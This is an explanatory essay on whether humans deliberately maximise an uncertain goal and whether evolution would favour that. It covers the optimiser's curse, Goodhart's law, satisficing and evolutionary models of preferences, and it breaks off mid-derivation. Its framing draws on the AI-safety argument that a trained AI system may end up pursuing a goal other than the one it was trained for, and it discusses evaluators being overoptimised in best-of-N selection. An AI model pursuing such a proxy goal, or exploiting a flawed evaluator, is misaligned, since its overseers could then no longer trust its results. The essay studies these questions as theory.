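# Are humans deliberate maximisers of an uncertain goal, and would evolution have made them so?

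## The claim, its source and its terms

Humans are products of natural selection, and they also plan, imagining what an action would lead to and choosing with that result in mind. How these two facts fit together is an old question spanning evolutionary biology, economics and psychology. Economists commonly model people as agents that maximise something, such as utility or income, and many biologists model animals as agents that maximise their reproductive success. Neither kind of model shows whether anything inside the person or animal actually does the maximising, or whether natural selection would have favoured a mechanism that does.

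A commenter on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, thought it nearly obvious that selection in the ancestral environment would not have produced humans who "deliberately try to maximize the value of a nebulous metric". The commenter listed three handicaps that such a maximiser would have faced: imperfect senses, a very limited ability to model the world, and an adversarial setting. The commenter made the point as an aside, without offering evidence, and half wondered whether other people found it as obvious.

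The aside was part of a dispute over a popular argument that an AI system trained towards one goal may end up with another, just as evolution optimised humans for passing on their genes and yet humans do not try to pass them on. The usual example is contraception. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who posts as So8res (2022), stated the claim about humans carefully, writing that people do not literally optimise for genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things they value. The forum dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* reproduces an earlier passage, which adds that when humans became able to reason abstractly, they could have begun to eat and mate out of concern for their genes, but instead they invented condoms and went on enjoying good food for its own sake.

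### Two meanings of "optimise"

The reply in the thread was that this argument is wordplay, because "optimise" changes its meaning halfway through.

In one sense, the word describes *deliberative maximisation*. A deliberative maximiser has an internal model of how good different states of the world are and how its actions would affect the world, and it takes whichever action the model rates highest. The thread's example is a chess engine that combines a value network with a tree search. The value network is a neural network that estimates how good a position is for the player. The search plays out possible continuations, uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to, and picks the move that comes out best. The engine can do this even in a position that no one has reached before.

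In the other meaning, it describes *selective shaping*, where a system behaves as it does because earlier systems that behaved that way were the ones that survived or left copies. The example here is the periodical cicada *Magicicada septendecula*, which emerges every seventeen years. So many cicadas come out together that predators are full long before they have eaten them all. A cicada that emerges in year sixteen or eighteen meets the same predators when they are hungry and have little else to eat. The off-schedule cicadas left few descendants, so the seventeen-year habit spread without any cicada understanding why it helped.

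Once the two senses are separated, the puzzling sentence means only that evolution selectively shaped humans to reproduce, and that humans do not deliberatively maximise their reproduction. Others on the forum have drawn similar distinctions. *Optimisation* separates selective from predictive optimisation in nearly the same way, and also applies the idea to economics, where profitable habits can spread without anyone calculating that they would be profitable. *Selection vs Control* draws a different distinction, in which a selection process produces candidates and gets direct feedback on the quality of each. Natural selection gets that feedback from what actually happens to organisms, whereas a planner has to rely on its own forecast, which is much faster and doesn't require organisms to die, but can be wrong.

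The thread's definition of deliberative maximisation is too loose, though. It asks only whether we can make reasonable predictions by *assuming* an internal model. An observer who assumed that cicadas count the years and reason about predators would predict their emergence quite well, so cicadas could qualify as maximisers. The distinction holds only if the internal model has to exist and drive the choice. We could test for this by changing the cicadas' circumstances. If all the predators vanished, a planner that knew about it could emerge in any year it liked, whereas the cicadas would still emerge every seventeen years.

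### Fitness, and what it means to maximise it

Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, borrows the philosopher Richard Burian's definition of natural selection as differential reproduction "in consequence of" differences in design. Under this definition, some individuals having more offspring than others is not enough. A storm that kills half a flock at random changes which birds breed, but it isn't natural selection because design did not affect which birds survived. On the same account, calling a feature an adaptation means claiming that its advantage over the alternatives was a significant cause of its existence. Every such claim is historical and comparative, because the trait had to do better than the rival traits that actually existed, under the conditions of the time.

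People call those conditions the *ancestral environment*. They differ from trait to trait, although the phrase suggests one place and period, typically the African savannah of the Pleistocene. The conditions that shaped the human eye, for example, are far older than those that shaped speech. For a claim about planning and goals, the relevant conditions presumably span both a long pre-human history of learning from rewards and a much shorter period of human foresight.

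*Inclusive genetic fitness* is the quantity in dispute. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced it because a gene can spread by way of relatives as well as by way of its bearer's own young. Frank (2013) sets out the rule that goes with it. Selection favours a behaviour that costs the actor *C* and gives a relative the benefit *B* when

*rB* > *C*,

where *r* measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so giving up one child's worth of reproduction pays, genetically, only if a sister gains more than two. Inclusive fitness adds up such effects instead of counting an individual's offspring. Nor is it a score that can be read off a single life: Symons, following the biologist Alan Grafen, denies that fitness is the number of children someone happens to have, since luck enters into that number.

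Birch and Okasha (2015) discuss the idea that organisms should *appear* designed to maximise their inclusive fitness. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch distinguishes four things biologists might mean by saying that selection maximises fitness. Two of them concern a population's average fitness: that selection reliably raises it, and that a population comes to rest exactly where it is highest. Both are doubtful, because they hold in simple models with one gene, random mating and fitness that does not depend on how common each variant is, but fail once several genes interact. In 1964, for example, the geneticist Patrick Moran built a two-gene model in which average fitness falls over time. The two claims fail more widely when an individual's success depends on what the others are like.

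Selection can lower the fitness of a whole population, as a toy case shows. Suppose everyone starts with a fitness of 10. A new variant gives each carrier 1 extra unit but lowers everyone's fitness, carriers included, by 3*p* units, where *p* is the share of individuals who carry it. Carriers then have 11 − 3*p* and everyone else has 10 − 3*p*. Carriers are always one unit ahead, so the variant spreads until everyone has it, and by then everyone's fitness has fallen to 8 through selection alone. So the opening premise of the popular argument, that evolution "optimised" humans for fitness, is doubtful as a statement about evolution.

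Birch's remaining claims concern individuals. Ecologists work out which feasible strategy would be rational for an animal that wanted to maximise its fitness, then expect to find animals using it. The toy case is consistent with this version, since each bearer does better by carrying the variant, given what the others carry. (Game theorists call a state in which everyone's strategy is a best response to everyone else's a Nash equilibrium.) But sickle-cell anaemia is a problem for it. The disease persists where malaria is common because one copy of the gene protects people and two copies make them ill, so at equilibrium some people always have the worse combination. Defenders reply that such an equilibrium is temporary. Birch concludes that maximisation principles probably hold only under particular conditions, which biologists have to establish trait by trait.

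Birch is explicit that this style of modelling assumes nothing about minds. The organism may have any degree of cognitive sophistication, including none. An animal could match the fitness-maximising strategy perfectly without representing fitness at all. So showing that human foragers behave as fitness-maximising models predict would not show that anyone was trying to maximise fitness. The same caution applies to population size. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* one party points to the size of the human population as proof that evolution achieved its goal. A population of billions is evidence that past behaviour led to reproduction, but it is very little evidence of what people want.

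### What people pursue instead

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides gave the best-known statement of the alternative, that individual organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers" (quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, popularised the phrase among LessWrong readers in his November 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. Taste is the standard illustration. People still enjoy the kinds of food that improved fitness when calories were scarce. If taste buds tracked fitness, people on a diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers dull.

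This is a persuasive answer to the idea that people pursue fitness, but a much weaker answer to the idea that they maximise *anything*. A critic of the slogan remarked that, by the same logic, Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, executed instructions and did not maximise chess positions. But it plainly did both. Similarly, one of the adaptations that humans execute may be a planner.

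Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, gives roughly this picture. A brain without foresight cannot work out that fat eaten now will keep a child alive through the winter, but it can learn from rewards, so selection built brains that find fat rewarding. The reward is closely tied to the behaviour and only distantly to reproduction. When ancestral humans later acquired a general ability to plan, they used it to get more of what was already rewarding. *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives an everyday example of the same division of labour, in which evolution supplied the hunger and the author worked out that there was cheese in the fridge.

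*Proxy goals* are things people pursue for their own sake because they once tended to go with fitness. They make it necessary to distinguish two versions of the claim. The first is that people do not deliberately maximise fitness, and a single well-documented pattern of people knowingly giving up descendants for comfort or status would be strong evidence for it. The second is that people do not deliberately maximise any such quantity, including proxies. Contraceptive use is not evidence for this second version, because someone who uses contraception to have more sex, more money or a better career may be maximising one of those things very efficiently.

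### What selection would have favoured

Psychologists and anthropologists can study whether humans are maximisers by observing living people. Whether selection would have made them so is a separate question about designs that may never have existed, and its answer can differ. For example, humans might fail to maximise fitness because no fitness-maximising mutant ever arose, even though one would have outbred everyone else.

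In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky grants that a creature born with the relevant knowledge and wanting only to spread its genes is possible in principle, and would avoid the obvious mistakes. He argues that evolution did not build one because it modifies what is already there, and it is a small step from a reward-learner to a reward-planner but an enormous one to a creature rebuilt around a single abstract aim. There was also no concept to build it around, since nobody had an explicit idea of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. He argues that an agent who tried to maximise it without knowing about reciprocal altruism or costly signalling would have failed badly. In the comments on *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, an essay its author later withdrew, one participant suggests that the idea would first have to exist in the culture, and genes that made people receptive to it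 would then have to spread. This seems to be the only route open.

The commenter goes further than this, claiming that deliberate maximising was a bad bet under ancestral conditions, which implies that it would have been selected against even if it had appeared. Others on the forum hold nearly the opposite view, that a mutation that made people care directly about their fitness and left their other abilities intact would have spread quickly. None of these writers offers a model or data, so for now the disagreement rests on intuition.

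Ancestral humans' lack of a concept of inclusive fitness cannot fully explain why they did not deliberately maximise it. They knew what grandchildren were, and an overriding desire for them would have tracked fitness better than a taste for sugar does, without requiring any knowledge of biology. Yet most people like the idea of grandchildren but do not organise their lives around it. Either such a strong desire could not easily evolve, or it would have brought no net fitness benefit. The comment's argument depends on the second explanation.

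### Two senses of "adversarial"

The most natural reading of "adversarial setting" is a setting with opponents, meaning others who gain when the agent chooses badly. Foxes and rabbits are each other's opponents, and rivals for a mate or partners in a bargain often are too. An opponent who can work out what an agent wants and how it decides can arrange matters so that the option that looks best to the agent is the one that suits the opponent.

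A second sense requires no opponent. A planner has an *evaluator*, the part that scores the options, and the evaluator makes errors. A wide search turns up more options that are truly good, but also more that the evaluator overrates. In *Don't Over-Optimize Things*, a man named Bob looks for a way to get from one city to another. He first thinks of a taxi and the train, which are common because they usually work. As he keeps searching with an imperfect grasp of what the trip is for, his plans get worse, even though nobody is trying to trick him. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* makes the more general claim that wherever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect stand-in for a goal, a pressure arises that tends to make the stand-in worse.

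The comment seems to refer to the danger from opponents, which calls for different remedies than the danger from one's own errors. It may help to be unpredictable to a rival or to model the rival in turn, while searching less or distrusting a score that looks too good helps against one's own errors. An experimenter can also distinguish the two dangers by removing the opponents and seeing whether more searching still does harm.

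### Five parts, and what would test them

The claim bundles together deliberate maximising, a vague quantity, poor senses, a limited model of the world, and opponents.

*Deliberate maximising* is the part most open to direct test. If people are told that the well they have always used is poisoned, a planner will stop going there at once, while a creature of pure habit will stop only after getting sick. Passing that test shows planning but not maximising, since a traveller can plan where to camp and still settle for the first dry spot. Evidence for maximising would be that people keep comparing options while a better one is worth the trouble of finding, and that their choices fit one consistent ranking. Steady reliance on habit, or on "good enough", would count against it.

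The *vague quantity* is harder to interpret, because "nebulous" might mean ill-defined or impossible to observe in time to guide a decision. Fitness is mostly nebulous in the second sense, since the result comes generations after the decision. If selection in formal models gave limited agents concrete goals with quick feedback, and not the remote goal of fitness, that would support the commenter. Social status is hard to reconcile with that view, because it is about as nebulous as anything people want, yet they pursue it with obvious energy and some skill.

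Nobody disputes that ancestral humans had *poor senses* and a *limited world model*, and so saw and understood only part of what affected them. But the same was true of every competitor, including those that ran on habit and fixed rules, and selection depends on how a design does against its rivals. The commenter therefore needs evidence that planners lose more than rule-followers as information gets worse, or that people who reason things out for themselves do worse than people who copy a recipe they cannot explain. If planners give less weight to bad evidence and stay ahead, the handicaps are real but don't support the commenter's conclusion.

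The part about *opponents* needs the same comparison. Some rivals exploit an animal's fixed response to a cue, so rule-followers get cheated too, which if anything favours a creature that can think about what its rival is trying to do. The commenter needs cases in which deliberately pursuing a goal makes an agent easier to exploit than simpler behaviour would. Because the claim is about all five parts together, it could still be right if no single handicap were enough to make a maximiser fail but the combination were.

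## Decision theory: what happens when a noisy estimate is maximised

Poor senses and a limited model of the world both put errors into a planner's estimates of how good its options are. Decision theorists have worked out how much an agent loses through these errors if it always takes the option with the highest estimate. The loss depends on the size of the errors and on what other options the agent had.

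### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a forager looks at several berry patches from a distance and walks to the one that seems richest. His judgements are unbiased, meaning that his errors about any given patch average out to zero. But he is likely to have overrated the patch he chooses, because overrating a patch makes him more likely to choose it. On average, he will therefore find fewer berries than he expected. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

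*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints their figures. With three equally good options and normally distributed errors, the highest estimate exceeds that option's true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. The average excess is 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.54 with ten.

The curse doesn't depend on the normal distribution, as a short proof in Ben-Haim's notes makes clear. Write *E* for an option's estimate and *T* for its true value, and call the chosen option *c* and the truly best option *b*. Then

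*E*(*c*) − *T*(*c*) ≥ *E*(*c*) − *T*(*b*) ≥ *E*(*b*) − *T*(*b*).

The first step holds because no option is truly better than *b*, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than *c*. The last expression is the error on one fixed option, and this error averages zero. So the first expression, the forager's disappointment, averages zero or more.

Disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. With three options spaced one standard deviation of error apart, the average excess is 0.54 and the agent picks correctly 73% of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22, an error that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in a note.) Disappointment also shrinks when the estimates share an error. A forager who overestimates the whole season will overrate every patch equally, so the error doesn't affect which patch it chooses.

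How far should he mark down a promising estimate? Suppose the true values of patches follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and his errors follow another with mean 0 and variance σ². Estimates then vary for two reasons, and their total variance is τ² + σ². Only the part τ² reflects real differences between patches, so the expected true value of a patch with estimate *E* is

*E* × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

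If the average patch value isn't zero, the same fraction applies to the estimate's distance from that average. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that animal breeders have long used this kind of calculation to predict how much of selected parents' measured superiority will appear in their offspring.

### Why noise alone does not defeat a maximiser

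If the errors have the same variance for every patch, the fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) is the same positive number for all of them, and multiplying every estimate by it leaves their order unchanged. The patch with the highest estimate therefore also has the highest expected true value, so it is the forager's best choice even though he will be disappointed by it.

This holds even when his senses are very poor. If there are twenty patches, with τ = 1 and σ = 3, nine-tenths of the variance in his estimates is error. The estimates have a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16, and the highest of twenty normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. His highest estimate therefore averages about 5.9, but the true value of the patch he picks averages only a tenth of that, 0.59. This is about two-thirds less than the 1.87 he would average with perfect senses, but still well above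 the 0 he would average by ignoring his senses and picking at random.

So this part of the commenter's case, taken alone, fails. Poor senses make a maximiser do worse than it would with good senses, but they don't make it do worse than its rivals.

### A dependable option among noisy ones

The result changes when the agent can judge some options more reliably than others. Suppose the forager also has a familiar patch that he knows is worth exactly 1, and the twenty unfamiliar patches are as before. A naive maximiser, which takes its estimates at face value, leaves the familiar patch because its highest estimate for the others is about 5.9. The patch it moves to is worth only 0.59 on average, so it does worse on average than a forager who stays in the familiar patch out of habit and never looks at the others.

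Searching more patches first lowers the naive maximiser's average, then raises it. With one unfamiliar patch on offer, it averages 0.74, because it often stays at home. With six, it averages only about 0.46. Beyond six, the average rises slowly, since the best of many candidates is better than the best of a few. The maximiser would have to inspect nearly eight hundred patches before leaving home did as well, on average, as staying.

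A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post by lukeprog, illustrates the same problem with boxes of gold coins. One box is labelled 50, accurate to within a coin or so. Nine others have labels with much larger errors, the highest of which is 60. A naive chooser takes the box labelled 60 and gets 45 coins, because all nine of those boxes held 45.

The post recommends Smith and Winkler's remedy of using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation before comparing options. In the patch example, this multiplies each unfamiliar estimate by one-tenth and leaves the familiar value alone. The comparison is then 1 against 0.59, so the forager stays. Hu and Tang derive the general rule for an agent deciding whether to replace what it has. The agent should switch only when the apparent gain exceeds −μσ²/τ², where μ is the average true effect of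 switching. Here μ is −1, so an unfamiliar patch must look more than 9 better than the familiar one. Among twenty patches, one looks that good about once in sixty-four occasions.

The remedy requires knowing how large one's own errors are, which the naive maximiser did not know. Suppose the forager believes that σ is 1 when it is really 3. He then discounts his estimates by half instead of nine-tenths, values the best patch at nearly 3, and leaves just as the naive maximiser did. To stay home in the typical case, he must believe that σ is at least about 2.2. So he has to know that most of what he sees is noise, but his figure for σ can be some way off. Mudd (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, likewise reports that a statistical correction performed well in simulations that broke its assumptions about sampling and selection.

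Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy requires someone to supply these distributions. An individual can learn them by comparing forecasts with results, but this works for choices that come up every week and hardly at all for choices made once in a lifetime. We need models of selection to determine whether natural selection could supply the knowledge instead.

Another remedy, which requires no prior, is to look again. A second, independent estimate of the winning patch is free of the curse because it was not used to choose that patch, and it will average 0.59. It is still noisy, though, and with errors this large it would exceed 1 about 45% of the time.

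Hu and Tang tested these ideas over many decisions. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, keeping a new version whenever it scored better on a small set of test questions, and separately measured each version on 600 questions not used for selection. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of proposed changes were real improvements. In a pre-registered study, the final versions' scores on the selection set exceeded their true accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256, which is about what theory predicts for the curse.

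More surprisingly, correcting for the curse didn't help much. A rule that discounted scores by their reliability, calibrated on earlier runs, did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored higher. One possible reason, which Hu and Tang call lock-in, is that the current version owes part of its score to luck, so a new version must beat an inflated score to replace it. This would make the naive rule unintentionally more cautious. They did not isolate this mechanism, but if it is right, overrating an existing habit gives some protection against switching to a new one that is also overrated.

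Correcting an estimate also does not necessarily lead to a better choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that common corrections for the curse make the estimate more variable, sometimes so much that a decision-maker can no longer tell whether the winner is worth adopting.

### When wider search does harm

In the patch example, looking at more patches eventually helped because the errors were well behaved. Other kinds of error get worse the harder an agent searches. These are usually discussed under *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

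Regressional Goodhart is another name for the optimiser's curse. Choosing an option for its high estimate also selects for a high error in that estimate. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four types of Goodhart's law to beat, since Bayes' rule deals with it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the original law wasn't about this effect. The objection seems right for the present question, because a regressional error that is the same size for every option doesn't change which option is best.

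Extremal Goodhart occurs when an agent searches beyond the range in which it learned what its measure means. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, a forager may have found that redder fruit was riper among all the fruit he has eaten, but the reddest fruit in the valley may come from a different, poisonous plant. Discounting redness by its past reliability would not protect him, because his experience includes no fruit from that plant.

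In causal Goodhart, the agent changes a proxy without affecting what it is meant to measure, as when a teacher raises test scores by drilling pupils in how to take tests. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals.

How often an evaluator makes very large errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers an estimate that is the sum of a true value and an independent error, and examines how the average true value of the options whose estimates clear a bar changes as the bar rises. If the error has light tails, so that huge errors are extremely rare, and true value has no upper limit, this average rises without limit. If the error has heavy tails and true value has much lighter ones, it falls back to the average for all options, because almost every option that clears a very high bar does so through a huge error. In the patch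 example, the average for all patches is 0, so a forager who held out for an extremely high estimate would do no better than one who chose at random.

Failing to gain anything in this way is less serious than doing harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues' results on raising the selection threshold also assume that error and value are independent, which they doubt is true in practice. They note that capping the evaluator's scores can avoid the problem. An appetite that can be filled has something like this cap built in.

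Search can do harm even without an opponent. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied systems in which a language model produces *N* answers and an imperfect evaluator picks the one it scores highest. They prove that results can get worse once *N* passes a critical value, and in their experiments on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with *N* and then fell. An evaluator can be right about nearly every ordinary answer but badly overrate a few rare ones. These rarely turn up in a short search, but a long one usually includes some, and the evaluator scores them highest. Their own method treats uncertain scores pessimistically, and they prove that it avoids this decline.

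An opponent can plant such errors deliberately. Return to the patches, and let one unfamiliar patch in a hundred be a trap, really worth −5, which an opponent has made to look worth 15. The familiar patch is still worth 1 to anyone who stays. The average results are:

| Unfamiliar patches inspected | Naive maximiser, no traps | Naive maximiser, traps | Discounts by nine-tenths, no traps | Discounts by nine-tenths, traps |
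|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.59 | −0.43 | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| 100 | 0.79 | −2.88 | 1.01 | −2.80 |

Searching a hundred patches instead of twenty makes the naive maximiser better off if there are no traps, but much worse off if there are. The chance of meeting at least one trap rises from 18% to 63%, and a trap looks better than any patch that isn't one. Discounting by reliability barely helps in a long search. Multiplying the trap's estimate of 15 by one-tenth gives 1.5, which is still more than 1, so an agent that has learned to discount ordinary noise also chooses the trap.

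An agent that knew about the opponent would do better. An honest patch looks worth 15 about once in a million times, and a trap turns up once in a hundred, so an estimate of 15 is close to proof of a trap. The fully informed maximiser therefore refuses any patch that looks worth 15. It leaves home only on the rare occasions when some other patch looks worth more than 10, and it averages about 1, much like the creature of habit that never looks. (The opponent could also disguise a trap as the familiar patch, and would then catch the creature of habit too.)

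The opponent in this example changed how the traps looked, but an opponent can benefit without changing any option's appearance. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, he sees which options the victim tends to overrate and arranges to benefit when the victim chooses them. A trader, for example, might take his largest margin on goods whose quality is hardest to judge. Margin and apparent quality may be unrelated across all his goods, but many of the goods that look best to a customer are overrated and have high margins, so the more carefully she picks the best-looking item, the higher the margin she pays.

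*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) works out what a decision-maker should do when others adjust the evidence to suit themselves. The more strongly the decision depends on the evidence, the more others gain by manipulating the evidence, and the less informative it becomes. The best policy is to commit in advance to giving the evidence less weight than it seems to deserve. The commitment matters because, as Frankel and Kartik explain in slides on the same result, a decision-maker looking at the evidence afterwards would want to give it more weight. This gives the commenter some support. An agent that works out the best response on each occasion will be tempted to break the policy that protects it, while an agent with a fixed disposition would keep to it. But an agent able to bind itself could choose that policy by deliberate calculation.

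### Rules that do not maximise

If naive maximising can do worse than staying at the familiar patch, perhaps a limited agent should use a different rule. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, proposed in the 1950s that people *satisfice*: they set a standard of "good enough" and take the first option that meets it. A forager whose standard is 1 stays at the familiar patch and avoids the problem.

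But the satisficer's advantage comes from having a dependable patch, not from his modest standards. If he had no such patch and accepted the first unfamiliar one that looked worth at least 5, the patches he accepted would actually be worth 0.64 on average, about what the naive maximiser got. Satisficing doesn't reduce the noise in an estimate, and if the errors have heavy tails, a demanding satisficer is the agent with the high threshold in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

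Defenders of maximising can also count the satisficer as a maximiser. Suppose an agent can judge patches perfectly but loses 0.1 in value with each inspection. A maximiser who accounts for that loss should inspect patches one at a time and stop when it expects another look to gain less than 0.1. With true values as before, this means taking the first patch worth at least 0.9, which requires about five looks on average. An observer could not distinguish this from satisficing unless the loss per inspection changed. A maximiser that learned the loss had risen would lower its standard, while an agent with a fixed standard would not.

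Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that simple rules which ignore some information can be more accurate than methods that use all of it, as well as taking less effort. A method's error depends on both its *bias*, the error it makes on average, and its *variance*, how much its answers change from one sample of data to another. Ignoring information can increase bias but reduce variance, and the simple rule is more accurate when the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias.

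In the patch example, if the forager predicts the value of one patch from his own noisy look, his average squared error is 9. If he ignores the look and guesses the average for all patches, the error is 1. The perfect Bayesian calculation reduces it only to 0.9, so ignoring the evidence gives him nearly all the benefit of weighing it correctly, and he doesn't need to know σ. But guessing the average doesn't help him choose among the twenty unfamiliar patches. It gives him no reason to prefer any of them, so he gets 0 on average, where the noisy maximiser got 0.59.

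Investment provides a real test of maximising a noisy estimate. In standard theory, investors estimate each asset's average return and risk, then calculate the best mix. A simple alternative, equal weights, is to put the same amount into each asset. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested fourteen optimising models on seven datasets, and none consistently beat equal weights on new data. Errors in the estimates more than cancelled the gains from optimising. By the paper's calculation, the basic model would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, but in practice people used 120. Later results are mixed, and better models of volatility beat equal weights in some tests.

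The 3,000 months can support either side. They show that a maximiser with ordinary data loses to the simple rule of equal weights. But they also show that the maximiser's mistake was to trust its estimates, because an investor who knew how much data the calculation required would choose equal weights as the best available option. Todd and Gigerenzer, in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, argue that simple rules succeed by exploiting the structure of particular environments, so a rule that does well in one environment may fail in another, and an agent that can tell which environment it is in has an advantage.

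*Robust satisficing* is a third alternative, and biologists have applied it directly to foraging. Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, set it against the standard optimising model, in which an animal leaves a patch once its rate of gain there drops to the average for the whole habitat. Their robust forager asks instead how wrong its estimates could be before a choice failed to bring in enough food, and takes the choice that can tolerate the largest error. In the simplest version in Ben-Haim's notes, the robustness of an option is

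(estimate − requirement) / uncertainty,

or zero if the estimate falls short of the requirement. Say the forager knows the familiar patch is worth 1 give or take 0.1, and the best unfamiliar patch looks worth 5.9 give or take 3. If he needs 0.5 to get through the day, the familiar patch has a robustness of 5 and the unfamiliar one 1.8, so he stays. If he needs 2, the familiar patch can't feed him and he should take the gamble. This seems a sensible way for a hungry animal to behave, and it needs no probabilities. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend it to people for the same reason.

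The rule is still subject to the curse. If the requirement is 0.9, robustness is 1 for the familiar patch and 1.7 for the unfamiliar one, so under the rule he should leave. But the unfamiliar patch has an expected true value of only 0.59 and roughly a 37% chance of meeting the requirement, while the familiar one has about an 84% chance if its uncertainty is a standard deviation. The rule measures robustness from the raw estimate, which the search has already inflated. Ben-Haim proves that the most robust option can also be the one most likely to succeed, but his example with normal distributions assumes that true values centre on the estimates, which isn't the case after a search for the highest estimate.

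Robust satisficing is a kind of maximising. In the formulas in *Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (2020), one rule picks the option with the greatest estimated result, and robust satisficing picks the option with the greatest robustness. A critic in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) questions whether robust satisficing differs from the older advice to prepare for the worst case, but Ben-Haim maintains that it does. On either view, the robust forager still compares options and takes the one that scores highest.

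So a maximiser that allows for its own errors and for the time and effort that thinking takes may end up with any of these rules. But working out which rule is best also takes time and effort and is prone to error, and an agent that tried to optimise that calculation would face the same problem again. At some point it has to use a rule that it hasn't justified. A forager might have inherited his rule, or copied it from his parents, without anyone having calculated anything. He isn't a maximiser just because a well-informed maximiser would have chosen the same rule.

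### The conditions under which theory supports the claim

Theory supports the commenter only when the maximiser has something better to fall back on and doesn't recognise it. Suppose the dependable option is worth *d* and there are enough noisy alternatives that a naive maximiser nearly always leaves. It then loses to a creature of habit when

*d* > *m*τ²/√(τ² + σ²),

where *m* is the average height of the best of that many standard normal draws. For twenty patches with τ = 1 and σ = 3, the right-hand side is 0.59. A familiar patch worth 1 makes habit the winner. If drought reduces that patch to 0.5, the naive maximiser wins, bad eyesight and all. Larger errors favour habit, while a more varied world, with a larger τ, favours searching.

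The maximiser must also be unaware of how unreliable its estimates are, or unable to act on that knowledge. In the example this means believing that σ is below about 2.2. A maximiser that correctly allows for the unreliability leaves home only when leaving is the better choice, so the creature of habit can at most equal it, ignoring the energy used by the extra thinking. That energy could still leave the maximiser worse off. In the example with no traps and twenty patches, perfect discounting gains only about 0.001 over never looking at all, so a brain that used more energy than that would do worse than habit unless the familiar patch sometimes failed.

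When opponents are present, a maximiser can do worse than an agent that follows habit, even if it knows how large its errors are when no one is deceiving it. This can happen if the maximiser searches widely without realising that an opponent has arranged the options, and if habit is harder to exploit than search. Whether habit is harder to exploit depends on whether the opponent can more easily fake a new opportunity or a familiar one.

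## Models of selection: which goals would a limited agent be given?

The naive forager among the berry patches left home too readily because he did not know how noisy his estimates were. An inborn fondness for home could make up for this. If the fondness were worth 9, the margin that the Bayesian calculation required, he would stay and leave on the same occasions as a forager who had done the calculation. Naive foragers without it would have eaten less and left fewer descendants, so selection could spread the fondness.

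A fixed liking is a crude substitute for knowledge, though. If drought reduces the familiar patch to 0.5, an informed forager moves when the best of the twenty unfamiliar patches looks worth more than 5, which happens about 69% of the time. The forager who is fond of home moves only if the best one looks worth more than 9.5, which happens less than 3% of the time. Several economists have worked out when selection would favour such likings over a plain desire for descendants.

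### A liking that corrects a mistake

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) models about the simplest decision in which the question can arise. An agent accepts or rejects an option, such as a chance to eat. It succeeds with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects, where success means something like surviving long enough to reproduce. The agent does not see these probabilities but gets a noisy signal of each, *s*ₚ and *s*_q. It turns both signals into estimates using the same rule, φ.

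Everything else depends on restricting the agent to this single rule. One signal may be much more trustworthy than the other, but the agent can't discount them differently, as a good statistician would. Samuelson and Swinkels defend the restriction by comparing two traits that selection might have to produce. If some agents like carrots a little more than others do, selection only has to keep the ones whose choices work out. Producing a brain that knows about vitamin A and its effects on the body means searching a vastly larger space of possible brains. The agent also can't learn everything it needs in one lifetime, since famine may follow many generations of ample food.

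Success gives the agent a utility of 1 and failure gives it 0. The act of accepting gives it an extra utility *y* whatever happens afterwards, so *y* measures how much it likes eating for its own sake. The agent maximises expected utility, which means that it accepts when

*y* + φ(*s*ₚ) − φ(*s*_q) > 0.

An agent with *y* = 0 eats only because it expects eating to help it survive and reproduce. To find the *y* that selection would favour, write Δ for the true difference *p* − *q*, and δ for the agent's estimate of that difference. Proposition 1 of the paper says that the best *y* satisfies

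E{Δ | δ = −*y*} = 0.

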